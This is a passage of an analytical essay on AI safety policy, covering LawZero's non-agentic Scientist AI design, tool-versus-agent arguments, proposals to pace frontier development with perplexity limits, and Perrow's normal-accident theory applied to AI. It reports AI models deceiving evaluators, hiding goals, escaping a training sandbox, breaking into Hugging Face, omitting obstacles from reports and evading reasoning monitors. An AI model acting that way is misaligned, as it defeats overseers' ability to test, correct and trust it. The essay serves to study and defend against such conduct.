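To avoid imitation, Scientist AI's developers would label the training text. A blog post saying that coffee cures colds would go in as "this blogger claimed that coffee cures colds", which is true whether or not coffee works. The part that answers questions, called the Predictor, has to estimate the probability of the claim itself. Suppose the other evidence gives it a 1% chance, and such a post would appear 50% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

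**(50% × 1%) ÷ (50% × 1% + 10% × 99%) ≈ 4.8%**

So the Predictor should treat the post as weak evidence, whereas a model trained to imitate it learns to repeat the claim.

The other part, the Explainer, generates statements that might be relevant to the question, such as "the blogger sells coffee". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and averages over them to reach its answer. The Explainer can therefore propose speculative statements without determining the answer, and people can read the statements used to reach it.

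Bengio and colleagues require "consequence invariance" to avoid rewarding the Predictor for influencing events. Developers reward it for fitting a fixed set of evidence, and never for anything that happens after people use its answers. They also can't choose between two trained versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. Rewarding forecasters for being right after the event favours those who can make their forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

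The Predictor also helps screen its own answers. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. Separate code compares that with the chance of harm if no answer is given. If that chance is 1%, releasing the figure multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so the code withholds it.

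### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the screening in place:

**chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C**

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors that score similarly on the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly.

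Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages and wrongly passes 100 harmful ones to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their proof doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a great deal to the illustration, though, just as it does when two modules might share a flaw. A Predictor that underrated manipulation in general would make all 10,000 errors from one cause. If one untrained Predictor in a million had that flaw, R would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors. They expect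 C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, which is plausible but unproven.

The proof also covers only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

LawZero's practical work is at an earlier stage. The July 2026 safety case describes what labelling text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that month for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

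In one of their experiments on other developers' models, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell two types of disturbance apart. Developers have used one of these, called dropout, during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training and behave differently, which would make tests for hidden goals less reliable.

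### Testing whether a predictor stays non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues explain consequence invariance with a simple game that could be the basis of a good experiment. A counter moves one step left or right each round. Before each move, the Predictor publishes the probability that the counter will move right. Publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes that forecast accurate, so the Predictor cannot gain accuracy by choosing one number in that range over another.

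A Predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to steer. By always forecasting 75%, it would move the counter half a step to the right per round on average, and reach +10 in about 20 rounds. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images:

**forecast at position −z = 100% − forecast at position z**

To pass the test, a model that forecasts 60% at +5 must forecast 40% at −5. A model steering towards +10 would fail because it would forecast more than 50% at both positions.

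Researchers could train a series of Predictors, from small to very large, and give each one many such games disguised as ordinary forecasts about bank runs or traffic. They would measure how consistently each model's forecasts pushed events towards one outcome. They should also train some models to steer events, to check that the test can detect steering. If the push stayed near zero as the other models became more accurate, that would be good evidence that models can become more capable without acquiring goals. If the push grew with ability, developers should stop treating the larger models as non-agentic.

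The games would have to vary, because a model that always pulled the counter towards zero would pass this one. A model that recognised the test could also hide its goal. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a more direct search, which is to train many Predictors from different random starting points and look for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

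### Answering a question about the power grid

Suppose two power lines supply a city and a storm cuts one. The other now carries 1,100 megawatts, 100 more than its limit, and will overheat in 15 minutes. Plants inside the city need to generate 100 megawatts more, and plants outside 100 less. But the records list one city plant, Eastside, as available although it is shut for repairs.

If an agent controls the plants, it orders the changes within seconds. Eastside doesn't respond, so the grid runs short of power, and the agent orders changes at other plants while the first ones are still taking effect. A question-answering system produces the same faulty plan, but nothing happens until an operator acts on it. If the operator phones Eastside first, the mistake uses up perhaps three of the 15 minutes.

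| Link | With an agent | With a question-answering system |
|---|---|---|
| Model to other software | Anything its permissions cover | Disappears |
| Orders to power plants | Sent by the model | Moves to the operator |
| Checking results and choosing the next step | Done by the model | Moves to the operator |
| Gathering more data | Done by the model | Moves to the operator |
| Several control rooms relying on one model | A flaw causes the same bad orders everywhere | Stays: a flaw causes the same bad advice everywhere |

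The question-answering system loosens the coupling, but the model is just as hard to understand. The benefit also depends on the operator making that phone call. If the operator copies every plan straight into the control system, the plans take effect unchecked, as an agent's would, only more slowly. And if the line could last only 30 seconds, nobody would have time to ask a question. Grids already handle such emergencies with protective relays, much simpler devices that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

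### Answers that change the world

Even Google Maps affects traffic, because drivers follow its directions. The writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this can make everyone's journey worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars. If the drivers split evenly, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows drivers a quick shortcut that lets them use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to use it takes only about 40 minutes. Once everyone uses it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody can save time by switching back, since that would take 85 minutes. The app gave each driver the best route available, but everyone arrives 15 minutes later than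 before.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. If a trusted AI puts a bank's chance of collapse at 2%, customers may stay calm and the forecast may be right, but a forecast of 90% may also be right because it may lead customers to rush to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Predictor work out what would follow from publishing each figure. If several figures would prove accurate, separate code would choose one using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the figure with the lowest predicted harm.

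That is better than leaving the choice to a hidden preference in the model, but it is still a choice about what happens to the bank. A system that millions of people consult has considerable influence even if it can only produce numbers.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent by writing a short program around it. The program uses the predictor to list possible next actions and identify the one most likely to achieve the goal, then carries out that action, records the result and repeats. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion of tool AI, wrote, "Tools can be used to build agents."

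A language model can come close to being an agent even without such a program. Branwen considered this worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. A system that can predict what an expert programmer would type next can already do much of the programmer's job.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their Predictor inside an agent, and LawZero is researching ways to do it safely. They would put the agent's goals and actions in code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would check each action for likely harm. This is an advantage over goals that are hidden inside a network, but an easily read instruction such as "increase profits" can still lead to a dangerous plan.

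The arrangement also works only while someone enforces it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can require the checks and limit how fast customers send questions. If outsiders get a copy, they can write their own program without the checks. Building a non-agentic model can make one company's system simpler and safer, but it can't stop others from building agents.

### What customers would give up

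Branwen argues that agents will displace tools, partly because they are faster. However fast the software becomes, a person who takes up half the time of each decision limits the whole process to twice its present speed:

**greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the time**

As AI gets faster, keeping a person in the process slows it down by a larger factor. If a model and a person each spend two minutes on a step, removing the person doubles the speed. If a later model needs only two seconds and the person still needs two minutes, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast.

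Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, run experiments and spend longer on the hard parts of a problem. He reasons that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to talk. This doesn't show that the agent would be as safe, because an agent that can limit itself to talking won't necessarily do so.

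Bengio and colleagues reply that separate code can run searches and use other software on the Predictor's behalf, as long as the training never rewards the Predictor for its effects on the world. This should recover some of the lost ability, but they leave the design of such systems to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of the Predictor's answers, the Predictor might still be worse than an agent at finishing a job.

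How people use coding agents mostly supports Branwen. Most Claude Code users have switched off at least some of its approval prompts, and people who find approving commands tiresome are unlikely to want to type them. If a job takes 120 actions and each takes a person 30 seconds, a system that only gives advice leaves them with an hour of work. But these users had already chosen an agent, so their habits may be weak evidence of what a doctor or a grid operator would want. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

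The loss is much smaller when the customer mainly wants information, such as a forecast, a second opinion on a diagnosis or a hypothesis to test. LawZero's first planned product is of this type. It would estimate whether an action proposed by an agent such as Claude or Gemini could cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. It might catch mistakes that a reviewer built on the agent's own model would miss, because its developers would train it so differently. But the agent would keep all its agency and connections.

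## Slowing AI development and release

Developers need time to build and test safeguards like these, and the next model may arrive before they finish. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. As chief executive of Anthropic, he was asking his own company to slow down along with its competitors.

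### Three speeds

Slowing AI can mean building more capable models more slowly, releasing them more slowly, or letting society come to depend on them more slowly. Each loosens a different part of the coupling:

| What slows down | What people gain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Longer to study one model before it helps to build the next | Businesses go on connecting existing models to more systems |
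| Release | Time to repeat tests and fix flaws before customers are exposed | The unreleased model can do harm inside the company or escape |
| Dependence | Another way to do the job if the model fails | A dangerous model can still harm people who never used it |

AI development has sped up by at least two measures. The best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Text prediction by OpenAI's models improved about seven times faster from early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

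Slower development would also reduce complexity a little, because staff would have longer to get used to each model's oddities.

A slower release gives the developer slack between finishing a model and exposing customers to it. It does nothing about accidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

How dependent society becomes on AI is mostly up to customers and governments. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to schedule operations. If it keeps staff who can do the scheduling by phone, a day without the model is a nuisance, but if those staff have left, the hospital may have to cancel operations. Keeping those staff also lets the hospital switch the model off when something looks wrong.

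Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, says society is already struggling to keep pace. Frontier AI systems had found critical security flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, and engineers were hurrying to fix them before criminals could use them. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects each new capability to set off another urgent project, and the projects to overlap. If each project takes six months and a new one starts every two months, three will be under way at any time, often competing for the same experts. If a new project started only every six months, those experts could finish each one before the next began.

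### How rivals speed one another up

Competing developers may share no software at all and still be tightly coupled, because a release by one puts pressure on the others to respond. Suppose two companies each plan to test their next model for 12 weeks, and each cuts its plan by a fifth whenever the other releases something. After four releases by its rival, a company would be down to:

**12 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.9 weeks**

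At no point would anyone have decided that five weeks was enough.

The pace of releases makes it hard for AI companies to slow down. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. That doesn't prove that Google tested any of them less, since teams can test several models at once. But at that pace, Google would release about seven models while a competitor spent three months on testing.

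Still, companies can resist the pressure. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

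OpenAI also slowed development in September. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI said it paused "at a real competitive cost".

Competition has advantages too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A slowdown that left one company in charge would remove competitive pressure but create the danger of concentrated power.

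### What developers have promised

By 2025 several developers had published safety frameworks in which they described what would make them hold back development or release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual form. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also says when it will test for them and how the results will affect its decisions about development and release.

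Some of these promises were explicitly tied to what competitors did. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter when it began in 2023, because it committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause alone, and the new version separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

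In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter condition on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. A rule about training covers accidents that a rule about release would miss. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and was still working on the framework.

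Developers have become less willing to promise to stop alone, and more willing to say that everyone should meet conditions before continuing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The difference matters because a company under production pressure can abandon a voluntary promise.

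In the United States the arrangements are still voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits and protections against AI entering systems it shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also backed faster data centre construction at the same meeting. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

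### Perplexity as a speed limit

An agreed limit must be based on something measurable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity when he called for industry-wide limits in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea of limits and proposed restricting how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

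Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time (a piece may be a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

**perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of those probabilities**

If a model gives three correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

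On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The loss score covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal scores for overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

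OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from later training.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure, since changes to training can worsen the score without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite.

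Auditors would notice that trick, but harmless technical choices also change the score. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits it into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/8 (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 for the second model), but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 2. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per piece would remove this difference. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts, though auditors might still have to inspect the training methods and data.

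The third objection matters most for safety. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow development while making it more dangerous.

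Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is close to Pachocki's position. He had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had acknowledged that leaving out later training was a problem. The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman's post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

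### Does a slowdown gain time?

The argument for slowing AI development assumes that slowing down gains time, that developers use the time to understand their models, and that what they learn leads them to redesign them. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the same accidents may happen later.

Limiting one part of AI development for a year delays progress by less than a year. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same underlying perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so a year under the limit would still bring at least six months' worth of improvement. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those companies. Companies under a limit would presumably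 put more work into the stages it didn't cover.

Progress may also resume in a jump. Suppose models improve by one unit a month, and developers stop building stronger ones for 12 months but go on researching better methods. When they start again, they can use everything they have saved up:

**lasting delay = length of the halt × (1 − share of progress saved up)**

If they saved it all, models would jump 12 units at once and there would be no lasting delay. If they saved half, models would jump 6 units and then stay six months behind where they would have been.

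A jump would make the system harder to understand, because a year of changes would arrive together. Larsen et al. call the saved-up progress an overhang and say that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. Delaying releases, for example, leaves companies with a stock of capable models they could release quickly. A leak could also give the saved-up methods to someone else.

They still favour a limit. Even if progress does jump, people will have had extra time to prepare, and the slowdown does harm overall only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs that benefit. Developers can also raise the limit gradually. In the example, if it rose by two units a month after the halt, models would take another year to catch up with the original trend, and people could study each step. Larsen and his co-authors would go further and limit research into better pretraining methods, but it is harder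 to check what researchers have discovered than what they have built.

Another objection is that a company that slows down alone lets others take the lead. Amodei thinks that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind.

This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but a weaker one against a short delay. A company that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on safety without falling behind. But companies don't know exactly how far ahead they are, since their rivals have unreleased models too. Published loss figures might help them estimate their lead, although a company that learned it was behind might hurry.

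The harm also depends on who takes the lead. The company that slowed down loses money, but the world is no less safe if the new leader is equally careful, whereas the delay may have made things worse if the new leader is reckless. A limit shared by all companies is the obvious way to prevent this, though a reckless company is the least likely to keep to it without enforcement.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would tend to keep the leader in front. Amodei may still be right about the risks, but this is a strong reason for someone outside the industry to set the limits and check them.

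### Does the time go into understanding?

People can easily waste the time, as OpenAI and the staff at Fermi both did despite early warnings. Production pressure also continues during a slowdown. If a company can't train a stronger model, its managers may move the idle researchers to new products or to training the limit doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. An automated researcher could help people understand models, but it could also speed up the development that a slowdown is meant to restrain.

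One remedy is to slow development by moving computing power to safety research. If a company reassigned 30,000 of the 100,000 chips it uses to improve its models, it would slow that work and give its safety researchers more computing power. An auditor could check the reassignment more easily than a promise to use the time wisely. The company could move the chips back, though, so this kind of slowdown also has an overhang.

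More time and more chips may still not be enough. A delay helps most with questions that take a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. Other problems may appear only in more capable models, and studying the present ones for another year would not prepare developers for them. That is a reason to move in small steps with a pause after each, rather than stop for a long time at one level of capability.

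### Does understanding lead to redesign?

People can know about a fault and still not fix it. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who wrote the memo about Davis-Besse understood the danger, but the company didn't warn its customers until after Three Mile Island.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case, because tests found a problem and OpenAI gave customers a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's testing, also describes more signs that it knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

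A model that recognises tests might behave well in them and worse elsewhere, so a better score is weak evidence that developers understand the model better. Replacing a model also leaves the connections between it and other systems unchanged. To loosen the coupling, a company would have to use the delay to narrow its agents' permissions, rebuild its sandboxes or separate services that can fail together.

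OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation would strengthen the link between understanding and redesign. If a training run can't continue until the company has explained how it will contain the risks, every day a fault goes unfixed costs the company money. Managers would then have a financial reason to fix the fault, but they would also be tempted to accept a poor explanation.

### When a slowdown ends

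A slowdown should have a stated condition that must be met before developers go on. Pachocki would hold developers at each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". This is the right kind of condition, but the milestone still has to be specified.

For example, outside testers could plant 300 cases of misconduct in the records of an AI company's agents, and the company could go on only if its monitors caught them all. A monitor that misses 1% of such cases would pass with a probability of:

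**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%**

So a pass would be good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in a hundred cases of misconduct, but only of the kinds the testers had thought of. A model that hides what it is doing may find others. The testers would need to invent new cases each time, and someone outside the company should judge the result.

Conditions of this kind are becoming more important because an older one is becoming harder to meet. Companies have often justified a release by showing that the model was too weak to do serious harm. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that models are becoming too capable for existing tests to show this. Developers then have to show that their safeguards work, which is harder.

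A six-month pause that ends on schedule whatever anyone has learned gives people time without requiring them to use it. At the other extreme, a government could forbid further development until someone proves that no future model will ever cause serious harm. Nobody could prove that, just as nobody could prove it about aircraft or medicines, so the halt would be permanent and would amount to abandoning frontier AI.

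There may be good reasons to abandon frontier AI, and some people openly call for a permanent ban. But they should defend that choice on Perrow's terms, by comparing the harm AI could do with what we would lose without it. People who instead require AI to pass an impossible test avoid making this comparison.

A reasonable condition can also prove impossible to meet. Altman and Brockman accept this possibility for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), writing that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. If developers worked on the safeguards for years and the monitors still missed planted misconduct, a slowdown meant to be temporary would become permanent for that kind of system.

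## Whether redesign answers the case for abandonment

Anyone who wants to keep frontier AI has to show that people can make it safe enough to live with. The argument that redesign would do this has four premises:

1. Frontier AI, or at least part of it, is in the dangerous quadrant, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight.
2. Measures that developers and customers could adopt would move it out.
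3. Those measures would stay in place under production pressure.
4. The harm still possible afterwards would be tolerable, given what people would lose by giving the technology up.

Agents that act quickly and without review on important systems are in the dangerous quadrant, but a model that only drafts text for someone to read is not. The claim that the measures would move these agents out of the quadrant is partly true. Sandboxes, delays, well-chosen approval steps and narrow interfaces can loosen the coupling, but they leave the trained network as hard to understand as before, and few of them have much of a track record in ordinary use.

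The argument depends on all four premises. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

### How ships used up the safety that radar gave them

Many captains sped up in fog once they had radar, and Collins explains why this went badly. The first ships with radar could trust their screens because the other ships were stationary or slow. As more ships got radar, they sped up too.

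Suppose two ships in fog can see each other at 0.4 nautical miles, and each is moving towards the other at 3 knots. They have four minutes to avoid a collision. Radar then extends their view to 2 nautical miles, and each speeds up to 15 knots. The captains have used the whole safety gain to go faster, so they still have four minutes, but a crash would be worse because each ship would carry 25 times as much energy into it.

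Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, reported 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the following eight. He thought radar was quite likely the reason. If traffic also grew by 57%, though, the risk to each ship stayed the same. Barratt (1976), in *Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Restricted Visibility*, found that over 80% of collisions in the Dover Strait during a 14-year period happened in poor visibility, and that most of the ships involved had radar. This shows that carrying radar wasn't enough to prevent the collisions, but it doesn't prove that radar caused them, because fog is dangerous with or without it.

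The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 is a clearer case of lost slack. The tanker was carrying oil to Milford Haven in Wales, and an agent for British Petroleum had warned the captain that if he missed high water there, he would have to wait five days. The ship also sat too deep in the water to enter the harbour even at high tide, so the captain wanted to arrive four hours early and pump oil between tanks, which would raise the ship by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a more direct but less safe route through the Scilly Islands.

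Fishing boats kept the tanker's captain from making his last turn when he wanted to. He was going at full speed, and six minutes later he realised that he had overshot the channel. He ordered a hard turn, but he had left the steering on automatic, and by the time he switched it to manual it was too late. The wreck spilled 100,000 tons of oil along the coasts of the English Channel.

Perrow concludes in *Normal Accidents* that production pressure had reduced the slack and made the voyage more complex and more tightly coupled. Most of the slack had gone before the captain chose his route. With a day to spare, he could have sailed around the islands, or slowed down when he saw the boats.

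Air traffic controllers face a similar temptation, because closer spacing means more flights. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) described "severe pressures to stress the system still further". Cutting the gap before landing from 3 miles to 2.5 lets 20% more aircraft land at the same speed. But the FAA allows this only under written conditions, so anyone can see how much of the margin controllers are using, whereas nobody was checking how much of it a captain used in fog.

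Making an activity safer can also attract more people to it. Perrow's example is skiing, where better equipment and smoother slopes brought in novices, who had accidents and ran into experienced skiers. The same could happen with AI agents. If redesign cut accidents per million actions by 80%, and companies responded by having agents do ten times as much, the number of accidents would double.

Some of the best evidence of lost slack comes from the engineers who think Perrow was too pessimistic. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its Shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch needed for the space station. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the Shuttle had little more than 4,000 critical components and over 3,000 waivers at any time, each of which allowed it to fly with a potential problem unresolved.

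### The same pressure on AI developers

Perrow thought the American nuclear industry had chosen efficiency over slack from the start. He noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving and safer than the American ones, but far less efficient.

An AI company can give up slack much more easily than a power company can, because a manager can raise an agent's rate limit or widen its permissions in a minute, whereas a reactor's design can't be changed overnight. Most users of Claude Code have switched off at least some of its approval prompts. The software company that doubled its output let human review decline, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Each gave up some safety for a benefit they could see, and none had to be reckless to do so.

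An insurer that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to demand precautions, but it may have a stronger financial reason to accept more risk. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving its premiums between currencies. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, then encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up riskier properties so that it would have more premiums to trade. The trading gains more than covered the extra claims, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

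AI companies may face even less pressure from insurers. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier AI development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings. Still, if a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth, so it has too little financial reason to preserve slack against a disaster of that size.

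Safety margins sometimes last. Air traffic control has kept its separation rules for decades, CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage, and OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in tests. Margins seem to last best when every competitor has to keep them and outsiders can check. Perrow thought secret organisations were the least likely to accept outside checks. He was thinking of intelligence agencies, but AI developers also keep some of their most capable models private.

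There is little reason to trust that a safeguard will last if a company can quietly turn it off. A rule that binds all developers and is enforced by inspectors is more likely to last, but in the United States the arrangements are still voluntary.

### The policy chart applied to AI

Even if the safeguards lasted and frontier AI left the dangerous quadrant, abandoning it could still be the right choice. On Perrow's policy chart, whether to abandon a technology depends on how much harm its worst accident could do and how much the alternatives would cost, and looser coupling may change neither.

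If redesign cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.1%, the total chance over 30 years would fall from about 26% to about 3%. Most countries would probably accept a 3% chance of a factory explosion that killed 200 people to keep an important industry, but a 3% chance of most of humanity dying would be appalling.

Perrow gave great weight to the size of the possible harm and distrusted calculations of its likelihood, with good reason. Piccard recalls that Shuttle managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. But likelihood still has to count, because a rule based only on possible harm would forbid building any dam above a town.

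The harm also depends on how exposed people are. When the Vaiont dam in Italy failed, nobody downstream had any warning, and 3,000 people died. When the Teton dam failed in the United States, people had a few hours' warning and only a few died. Perrow later argued that society should make its most vulnerable targets smaller, because organisations can't prevent every disaster. For AI, that might mean making sure hospitals can run without it, or having laboratory suppliers check who is ordering dangerous DNA. Such measures lower the potential for catastrophe without changing the AI.

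Frontier AI has too many uses to have a single place on the policy chart. These rough judgements take four of them separately:

| Use | Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting or translating text for a person to check | Low | Moderate, since people can do it more slowly | Tolerate and improve |
| Programming in an isolated copy | Low until someone installs the code | High for companies that rely on it | Tolerate and improve |
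| Running a power grid with no human operator | High | Low, since operators and simpler software already do it | Abandon |
| Building much more capable models | Possibly extreme | Uncertain, since most of the benefits are still to come | Disputed |

The last row is the hardest to judge. When Perrow wanted to close nuclear plants, he could point to other power plants with spare capacity. A ban on more capable models would leave today's models running, so the loss would be the medicines, discoveries and income that people never got. Nobody can measure that loss well. For DNA research, Perrow accepted large possible benefits as a reason to restrict the work instead of abandoning it.

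### What redesign can't remove

Redesign might not be able to remove two features of frontier AI: nobody fully understands the trained networks, and anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) can copy them. Similarly, a reactor's fuel keeps giving off decay heat however engineers arrange the pipes.

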